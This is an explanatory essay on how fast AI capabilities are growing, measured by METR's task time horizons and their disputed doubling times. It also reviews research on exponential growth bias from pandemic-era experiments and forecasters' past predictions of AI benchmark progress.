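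For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. With β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is still two hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to 12. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

This curve is also logistic, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths. It doesn't show whether progress from one model to the next follows an S-curve.

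According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how hard a task is. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work for two hours on its own, as people often assume, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

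### The doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line for models from 2019 to 2025 corresponds to horizons doubling about every seven months.

Small changes in the doubling time matter a lot over a year. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year.

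| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025 | about 3.3 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January 2026 task set | about 7 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | about 10 times |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 task set | about 17 times |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave an estimated doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, and its new set gave 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The new set lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

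For its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. The update's full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is seven and a half times the 320 minutes that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025. That increase is roughly what the faster trends would predict, though most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

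METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, though. METR rated attempts by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet whether the improvement is exponential.

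Premise 1 has good support for software tasks with checkable answers, where the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, or faster, for seven years. There is less evidence for other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but with very different horizons.

### How exact the figures are

By early 2026 the leading models failed few of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to estimate. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said she did not take the specific number literally. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them.

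In a note on its statistics, METR tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results. In one, it counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can only improve its record. A few careless failures on easy tasks make METR's method fit a shallower curve, which gives higher success rates on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

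When METR left out the tasks whose text is publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the horizon fell because a few tasks can strongly affect the estimate. The human times are also noisy, with about 80% of the estimated ones within a factor of four of the true value. The times for the tasks that look longest are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

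The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if METR had timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

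In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined whether a tenfold increase in the horizon always represents the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. So it is much easier for a model to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

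Their method predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They wrote that they were not challenging the exponential growth itself, since neither method uses release dates to estimate a model's time horizon.

The flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, probably exaggerates some of the progress in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Most of that increase was within the flat stretch. But the increase from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours was entirely above it and took another year, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be about five months, still shorter than the original seven.

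### Schrittwieser's eight-hour day

These measurements can test Schrittwieser's forecast, made in September 2025, that models would work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.8 doublings. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, a four-month trend would reach eight hours in March 2026 and the seven-month trend at the end of August 2026, so Schrittwieser's date falls between the two.

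By METR's main estimate, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, although METR's figure without the public tasks was slightly lower. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, for which it reportedly estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Because the whole interval is above eight hours, METR could be confident that Mythos had passed Schrittwieser's mark. It could not be confident by how much, because, as it noted that day, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

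The forecast was therefore right on METR's scale, but less right about an ordinary working day. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about an hour. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer working from the instructions alone. An employee who already knows the project could do many of the tasks faster, so eight hours on METR's scale is less than eight hours of that employee's work.

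### The S-curve objection

John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, has objected to the February 2020 comparison on the grounds that Covid cases followed a logistic curve. Cases in each wave roughly did, but the curve bent only after the virus had changed daily life almost everywhere. The objection weakens the warning about AI only if growth in AI capabilities slows early.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. On this reading, horizons were still growing, but by less each month.

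The logistic curve followed the data closely, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between curve and data) of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the three researchers fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so comparing the errors on the original scale favours the logistic curve. The researchers noted that the two methods had different targets.

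Fitting the raw times also means that the early models have little effect on the fit. If a curve predicts one minute for a model with a six-second horizon, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error, measured in minutes, is less than 1. If a curve is only 10% off for a model with a three-hour horizon, it misses by 18 minutes, and the squared error is 324. So the five models from 2025, out of 15 in total, largely determine where the curve bends.

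On METR's older task set, those five models had horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can easily come close to five points, especially if they rise at a fairly steady rate, as the middle of an S-curve does. The points are also uncertain. METR's interval for the last one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 81 to 411 minutes, and at the upper end the bend would disappear.

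METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off, as with the early case counts in the imaginary town.

The Wharton curve did imply a limit, though, that could be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its limit at its inflection point. METR's horizons for models released around the inflection point, June 2025, were around 100 minutes, so the limit would have been about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, more than three times that limit. The newer task set had raised METR's estimates for recent models, but by far less than that. By November, models were completing tasks that take people a week.

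Ge and colleagues called continued exponential improvement plausible, and said that they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. In their second model, AI capability is the product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve. One is the basic language model, and the other is "reasoning", in which developers train a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ge and colleagues estimated that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

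This idea is appealing because it explains how a long exponential could be made of parts that each level off. When one technology slows down, a new one takes over, and growth stops only when no new one arrives. In a simplified version with a fixed number of technologies, the growth rate provably falls each time one levels off, so the doubling time should get longer. METR's doubling times have become shorter, which suggests that new methods arrived or old ones sped up. The model may still be right about the long run, but it can't be used to predict when breakthroughs will stop coming.

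### How long a trend lasts

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the Wharton paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it will end around the time someone graphs it. UN forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the same of solar power growth, but both trends continued. Alexander ranks the Wharton paper first among examples of this mistake.

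Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters were wrong. He also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

He writes that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it, and that someone who doesn't should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, the law gives a trend of age T a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. That gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven.

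The formula follows from assuming that people are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A seven-year-old trend lasts at least two more years only if its total life is at least nine years, which means that at most 7/9 of its life has passed. The chance of that is 7/9.

That assumption is questionable for AI, because people start arguing about a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life, rather than at a random moment. The answer also depends on what counts as the trend. The faster growth that METR measured from 2024 was not quite three years old at the end of 2026, so the same rule gives it about a 41% chance of ending within two years. Alexander admits he doesn't know what the distribution behind the 22% would mean for AI.

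The rule works better as an answer to people who say "all exponentials become S-curves" without giving a reason to think this one will bend soon. But even Alexander's figure leaves more than a one in five chance that the trend changes within two years, which is a lot for anyone planning a career or a government budget around it.

### From test tasks to real work

An exponential trend on METR's tasks matters to the February 2020 comparison only if it is evidence about the work people actually do. In November 2026, the investor and author Ramez Naam argued that it is fairly weak evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how well AI handles tasks inside those companies.

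Naam used the 80% success rate. According to Faisal, Naam found that the time horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-based estimates for matching models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

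The longer horizons in this comparison come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number, into hours on METR's scale. METR did not measure them, so errors in the conversion affect the ratios. Naam lists this objection to his own argument, along with the possibility that employees give AI some impossible tasks. Such tasks could have a large effect at the 80% success threshold. If a hypothetical 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

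Whether the gap is growing matters more to premise 1 than its size. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's performance on real work would trail its performance on tests by a year and a half but still grow exponentially. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests, and nobody can infer its progress there from METR's chart. But his evidence covers only a few months at one company, which is even less data than the Wharton paper used.

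Other evidence suggests that the difference he found is real. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, in which they try a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Training them this way to choose research topics is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether a choice was good.

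Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This counts against Schrittwieser's second forecast, that at least one model would match experts across many industries by the end of 2026. The result isn't decisive, because he based that forecast on GDPval, which covers many occupations, and Epoch AI tested the work of one small organisation.

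Premise 1 is therefore much more likely to hold for work that a computer can check than for work in general. Checkable work is still a large category and includes much of the programming companies do to build better AI.

### What drives the growth

Epidemiologists knew why COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially and what would eventually stop the growth, even though many of them got the numbers badly wrong in February 2020. They could separately study how many people a patient met, how easily the virus passed between them and how long a patient stayed infectious.

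Nobody has an account like this for AI. Forecasters know how fast companies are building data centres and at what cost. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding ways around a shortage of training data, and, as Alexander points out, nobody really knows why models keep improving as developers make them larger, or whether that will stop. METR found its seven-month doubling time by plotting results. No theory predicted that rate or predicts whether it will continue.

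The closest thing to contagion in AI is the use of AI to improve AI. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, each advance brings the next one closer, much as each infection leads to more. In a report on Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

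If this feedback is strong enough, the doubling time keeps shrinking and growth is faster than exponential. Outsiders can't check how strong it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The limit is harder still to identify. An epidemic in a city of 11 million can infect at most 11 million people, but a time horizon has no maximum known in advance. Shortages of electricity, money or chips could slow AI progress, as could the difficulty of checking long tasks, but nobody can say at what time horizon. People will probably learn where the limit is only after growth has begun to slow, and METR's confidence intervals are so wide that it could take several new models before anyone is sure.

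## Why people underestimate exponential growth

People who compare AI with February 2020 often say that the public can't grasp exponential growth. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, first with series of numbers, later with savings and loans, and in 2020 with coronavirus cases. Most people guess too low, and in one experiment the typical guess was too low by a factor of more than 60. Researchers call this exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", which means treating exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is.

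The evidence for the bias is good, but it is harder to say whether the bias explains how people react to AI, because participants in the experiments work from numbers, which most people don't have for AI.

### A formula for the error

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with a single adjustable number. Suppose something grows by a fraction i in each of T periods. The correct growth factor is (1 + i)^T. A biased person perceives this instead:

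perceived growth factor = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

Here α measures the person's accuracy. At α = 1 the second term disappears and the answer is correct. At α = 0 the formula becomes 1 + iT, a straight line. A person at this value adds the same amount in every period and forgets that the additions themselves grow. Someone in between compounds part of the growth and adds up the rest.

In the imaginary town with 100 cases that double every three days, i is 1 (growth of 100%) and each period lasts three days. People with different values of α would expect these totals:

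| α | Day 6 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 300 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 325 | about 1,010 | about 6,270 |
| 1 (correct) | 400 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

On day 6 the three guesses are too close for anyone to notice a mistake. By day 30, someone with an α of 0.5 expects only 6% of the true number of cases.

The formula also implies that the error depends on how a person divides up time. Doubling every three days is the same as growing by 26% a day. If the person with an α of 0.5 thinks in days, they have 30 periods to compound instead of ten, and their guess for day 30 falls from 6,270 to about 4,300. Levy and Tasoff point out that shorter periods give people more compounding to overlook.

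### Experiments with numbers and money

Levy and Tasoff credit Wagenaar and Sagaria with the first published experiment, in 1975. People continued series of exponentially growing numbers, and their answers quite closely matched what they would have got by raising the true growth factor to a power β, which would be 1 for an accurate person. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that β was typically below 0.2 and that giving people more of the series didn't help. With a β of 0.2, a 1,024-fold increase looks like a fourfold one, so a person who made this error about the town would expect 400 cases on day 30, even fewer than the straight-line guess of 1,100.

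In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) reviewed a seminal study of how lay people extrapolate exponential growth and judged it seriously flawed, though researchers increasingly cite it. Hamann did not dispute that people underestimate exponential growth, and took the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily do so. The evidence for this bias also depends more on later experiments, with other designs and larger samples, than on any single early study.

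In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. The participants extended straight-line trends accurately and with little bias, so the difficulty is specific to curves that keep getting steeper rather than a general inability to continue a graph.

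Levy and Tasoff tested their formula on 569 members of a nationally representative American panel. In the first question, one asset starts at $100 and grows by 10% in each of 20 periods, and a second asset doesn't grow. Participants had to say how much the second must be worth for the two to be equal at the end. The correct answer is about $673, but someone who adds $10 per period would say $300. Participants earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. They had a week to finish at home and could have used a calculator.

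About a third of participants had an α of zero, meaning their answers best fitted a straight line. Only 4% were almost exactly right, and the median α was 0.53. Older and better-educated people did no better than others. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a much higher average α, 0.84, though they may have been better at such questions anyway.

The bias causes large errors only when growth is fast or continues for many periods. At 5% per period for 20 periods, even a person with an α of zero guesses just 25% too low. *Intuition and exponential growth*, a study of how people judge the spread of disease, also found that the bias was more common when the disease spread faster.

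Researchers still disagree about the mental process that leads people to underestimate exponential growth. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, wrote that the underestimation was well documented but the mental computation behind it was unclear. He had assumed that people recognise a series as exponential but misjudge how fast it grows. Jones instead favoured a polynomial model, in which people extend the series along a curve such as 1, 4, 9, 16, which gets steeper but eventually falls far behind exponential growth.

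If people underestimated exponential growth only because they misjudged the rate, telling them the rate would correct the error. Levy and Tasoff's participants saw the growth rate in the question, but most still answered incorrectly, so at least for them, the problem must have been working out how growth compounds.

People are also poor judges of their own mistakes. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that the price participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much that help would improve their answers.

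### Guessing at the pandemic

The epidemic let researchers test the bias on something people cared about and heard about every day. In the first of three studies by Lammers and colleagues, Americans guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Although the growth had already happened, they underestimated it by 46% over the whole period.

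Conservatives underestimated the virus's exponential growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's habit of playing down the virus. That is plausible, though a correlation with political views can't show that his remarks caused the difference. The correlation does suggest that people's perception of growth depends on whom they listen to as well as on their arithmetic.

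*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports the most dramatic error. The study surveyed 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities online on 25 and 26 March 2020. One group read about a country with 974 cases, growing by 26% a day, and estimated the total after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the group guessed too low.

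These students had agreed not to use calculators. They were paid the same whatever they answered, so some may not have tried very hard. But nearly all their wrong guesses were too low, and carelessness alone would have made some too high as well.

Most of them also knew about the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had done on the same question, 83% of this group correctly said that the others had guessed too low, though most of the group had done so themselves.

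The students were even worse at estimating how many cases would be prevented by slowing the disease. If measures such as social distancing cut the growth rate from 26% to 9% a day, the country would have about 13,000 cases after 30 days, which is about 986,000 fewer than without the measures. The students' median estimate of the number prevented was 8,600. Many gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures. So people can underestimate the benefit of slowing exponential growth even more than they underestimate the growth itself.

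*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) found that the more people underestimated future cases, the more optimistic they were about the economy and their own finances, and the more they invested in a risky asset. This correlation alone could mean that some people are optimistic about everything, including epidemics. But when Banerjee and Majumdar corrected the bias in a randomized experiment, participants invested less in the risky asset and their expectations for the economy became more moderate, which is better evidence that the bias itself had an effect.

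### What reduces the error

Researchers have had some success helping people estimate exponential growth by warning them about the bias, breaking the forecast into short steps, giving them feedback on earlier mistakes, or stating the growth in a different way.

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half the participants, in three sentences, that many people wrongly think cases rise at a steady pace, and that the number of American patients was actually doubling every three days. The warning made their estimates of recent cases curve upwards more, though still not enough. They also supported social distancing more strongly than the other half.

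This study doesn't establish that better arithmetic changed participants' minds, because the warning also told them the doubling time, an alarming fact that could have raised support on its own. The third study addressed this problem by giving all participants the current number of cases and the doubling time. They then forecast the total 15 days ahead, one group in five three-day steps and the other all at once. The group that used steps gave final estimates 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as high, and was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

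The higher support in the second and third studies was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024). If the instructions had no effect, differences at least this large would occur in about one in fifty and one in forty experiments. The evidence that the steps raised people's estimates is far stronger (p < 0.0001).

Banerjee and Majumdar compared short steps with three other corrections: showing participants their earlier prediction errors as numbers, showing those errors as graphs, and giving participants a range of forecasts from a statistical model. Short steps reduced the bias compared with no help, but each of the other three reduced it more. This is probably good news for anyone who wants to educate the public, since publishing a forecast is easier than persuading people to do the calculations themselves.

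Schonger and Sele changed only the wording. Some students read about a daily growth rate and others about the equivalent doubling time. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. Median answers were as follows:

| Question | Correct answer | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
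| Days until 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Days until 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days gained by slowing the disease | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The doubling time helped more than Levy and Tasoff's formula would predict. An answer of 15,000 corresponds to an α of about 0.3. If the students had kept that α and thought in ten doublings instead of 30 daily increases, they would have answered about 21,000, but the median rose to 256,000. This may be because people can double a number several times in their heads, while almost nobody can multiply by 1.26 thirty times.

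Asking about time seems to work even better, but part of the improvement comes from the scale. Missing one doubling halves a person's estimate of the number of cases, but changes an estimate of the time by only three days out of 30. The question about time also states the figure of a million, which people otherwise have to work out themselves. A correct median doesn't mean that most people are correct. Of those who read the growth rate, 42% still thought the country would take longer than 30 days to reach a million cases.

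*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports an older experiment in which people misperceived growth much less when they saw it as a shrinking quantity. When the quantity was presented as numbers, about a quarter of them gave the statistically correct answer. If the imaginary town has a million residents, for example, a newspaper could report one case for every 10,000 residents, then one for every 5,000, then one for every 2,500. Readers would see that there is a limit to how far the figure can fall.

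Kucharski recommends counting doublings for a similar reason. If each doubling takes a week, the number of doublings rises by one every week, and people handle linear growth well. He also suggests the rule of 72, in which dividing 72 by the daily percentage growth rate gives the rough doubling time in days. At 9% a day this is eight days, and at 26% a little under three. He attributes the bias mostly to familiarity with linear growth, such as a bath that uses twice as much water when it runs for twice as long. He doubts that people are born thinking linearly. Some Amazonian villagers and American kindergarteners space numbers by their ratios, so that 1 is as far from 2 as 4 is from 8.

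Not every attempt to correct this bias has worked. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 of their participants an interactive graph that showed how $100 would grow at the relevant rates. The graph had no measurable effect, even though it made the right answers to the simplest questions almost trivial to find. Levy and Tasoff suspect that people who would have used the graph were already using calculators or other tools. Lammers and colleagues suggest instead that people were more ready to learn about a disease that threatened them and filled the news.

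Nobody knows how long the gains in the pandemic studies lasted, because Lammers and colleagues measured support for distancing straight after the estimates, and Schonger and Sele tested each student only once. People who answer better a minute after reading a hint might return to their old answers a month later. Levy and Tasoff mention a more encouraging experiment in rural China. The economist Changcheng Song found that explaining compound interest face to face, together with financial advice, had a large effect on how much people saved, though this takes far more effort than showing people three sentences on a screen.

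### Does the bias explain how people see AI?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested exponential growth bias on AI progress. People who cite the bias to explain public calm about AI are therefore applying a finding about money and disease to a different subject.

These experiments are hard to apply to AI because most people have never seen a series of numbers for it, such as the one METR publishes, so they can't be misreading one. They have used a chatbot now and then and read some news. They may well draw bad conclusions from this, but probably not the same ones as people in the experiments.

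Schrittwieser and Shumer complained about people who dismiss AI after one failure or judge it by an old tool. These people expect AI to stay roughly as it is, or as it was when they last tried it. Levy and Tasoff's formula doesn't describe them, because even a person with an α of zero expects linear growth. They would learn more from trying a current model, or from seeing what the models of two years ago could do, than from a lesson on compounding.

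Suppose, though, that people did follow METR's time horizons and extended them in a straight line. How wrong would they be? That depends on how many doublings they are looking ahead:

| What is growing | Period ahead | Doublings | Correct growth | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases, doubling every 3 days | 30 days | 10 | 1,024 times | 11 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
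| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 3 years | 5.1 | 35 times | 6.1 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 4.3 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 3 years | 10 | 1,024 times | 11 times |

On METR's original seven-month trend, someone with an α of zero would make a one-year forecast that is only about 17% too low. The table slightly understates the error because it assumes that the person knows the doubling time. Someone who drew a line through the last two points would expect 1.9-fold growth instead of 3.3-fold, since the latest doubling added only half of the current total. Even that error is small compared with the ones people made about the epidemic.

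On the faster trend, someone would take three years to become as wrong about AI as they could have been about Covid-19 in a month. During that time they would see many new models and could revise their forecast, and Banerjee and Majumdar found that feedback was among the most effective corrections. The bias is therefore a poor explanation for why someone isn't worried about AI this month. It could matter a great deal to a student choosing a degree or a government planning a pension system, because they have to decide years ahead and can't easily change course.

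Another problem is the choice of what to measure. A time horizon that grows tenfold doesn't make AI ten times as useful. If each doubling of the horizon let AI take over another 5% of the tasks in a job, exponential growth in the horizon would produce only a straight-line rise in AI's share of the job. An employee who expected steady improvement would not be underestimating AI. In another job, AI might be useless until its horizon reached a week and then take over most of the work at once. Researchers would have to study actual jobs, not how people think about growth, to find out which pattern is more common.

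The experiments also don't support the idea that people who raise the alarm are immune to the bias. There is some evidence for Altman's view that working on exponential growth makes people better at recognising it. Lammers and colleagues cite an earlier finding that experience of hyperinflation in Israel in the early 1980s made people more receptive to help with exponential growth. But they also cite research in which people with more mathematical training or relevant experience of growth still showed the bias. Schonger and Sele's students could spot the error in others and still make it themselves.

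The corrections may be easier to apply to AI than the diagnosis. METR already reports a doubling time, a wording that helped the Swiss students. It is also simple to ask when growth will reach a given size instead of how large it will get, which seemed to help them even more. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the trend continues, reaching tasks that take a working year, or about 50 weeks, would take 5.6 doublings. That is about 20 months at the faster pace, or a little over three years at the slower one. Readers can easily compare these periods with the length of a degree or a mortgage.

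### Extending a trend too far

In most of these experiments, the exponential formula determines the correct answer, so participants are hardly ever wrong to assume that growth will continue, but outside the laboratory that assumption can be wrong. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) notes that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential eventually reach a limit, and that a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. In the imaginary town, unlimited doubling eventually produced far more cases than there were people to infect.

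Forecasts of exponential growth can be wrong long before their numbers become absurd. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues correctly told their participants that American cases were doubling every three days. The country had around 200,000 confirmed cases on 1 April. At that rate, five more doublings would have brought the total to 6.4 million by the middle of the month, but it didn't reach that number until September. Growth had slowed, partly because people stayed at home.

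In the third study, some of the people who estimated the final figure directly may have given a low number because they expected distancing to work, and the study would have treated their answers as underestimates. The short steps pushed people towards the exponential formula, whether or not the epidemic was going to follow it. The first study doesn't have this weakness, because it asked about days that had already passed. Schonger and Sele also avoided it by using an imaginary country and fixing the growth rate in advance.

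Corrections that rely on arithmetic can help people compute a forecast quickly, but people need other evidence to judge how long growth will continue. A correction can even lead people to overestimate slightly when growth is slow. Among students who read that cases doubled every eight days, the median answer was 15,000, while the true figure was about 13,000.

People can also underestimate exponential growth because they are afraid of expecting it to last too long. In February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases. They may have understood exponential growth but expected it to end too soon.

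A low forecast for AI therefore isn't proof of bias. Someone who expects the length of task that AI can finish to grow only threefold in the next two years may have added where they should have multiplied, or may have good reasons to think that chips, electricity or money will run short. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people how many times as long the tasks will be in two years if their length doubles every four months, and then how likely it is to keep doubling at that rate. The correct answer to the first question is 64, but people who get it right could still disagree widely about the second, which has no known answer yet.

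## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Professional forecasters understand compounding, and some follow AI closely. If they have also underestimated AI progress, misunderstanding compounding can't be the main reason people underestimate AI. Forecasters record their predictions with dates and probabilities, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a large tournament in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and the institute asked them 172 questions. By September 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

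Four of the 38 questions asked how well AI would do in particular tests. The table shows the chance each group gave to the result that AI actually achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
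| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

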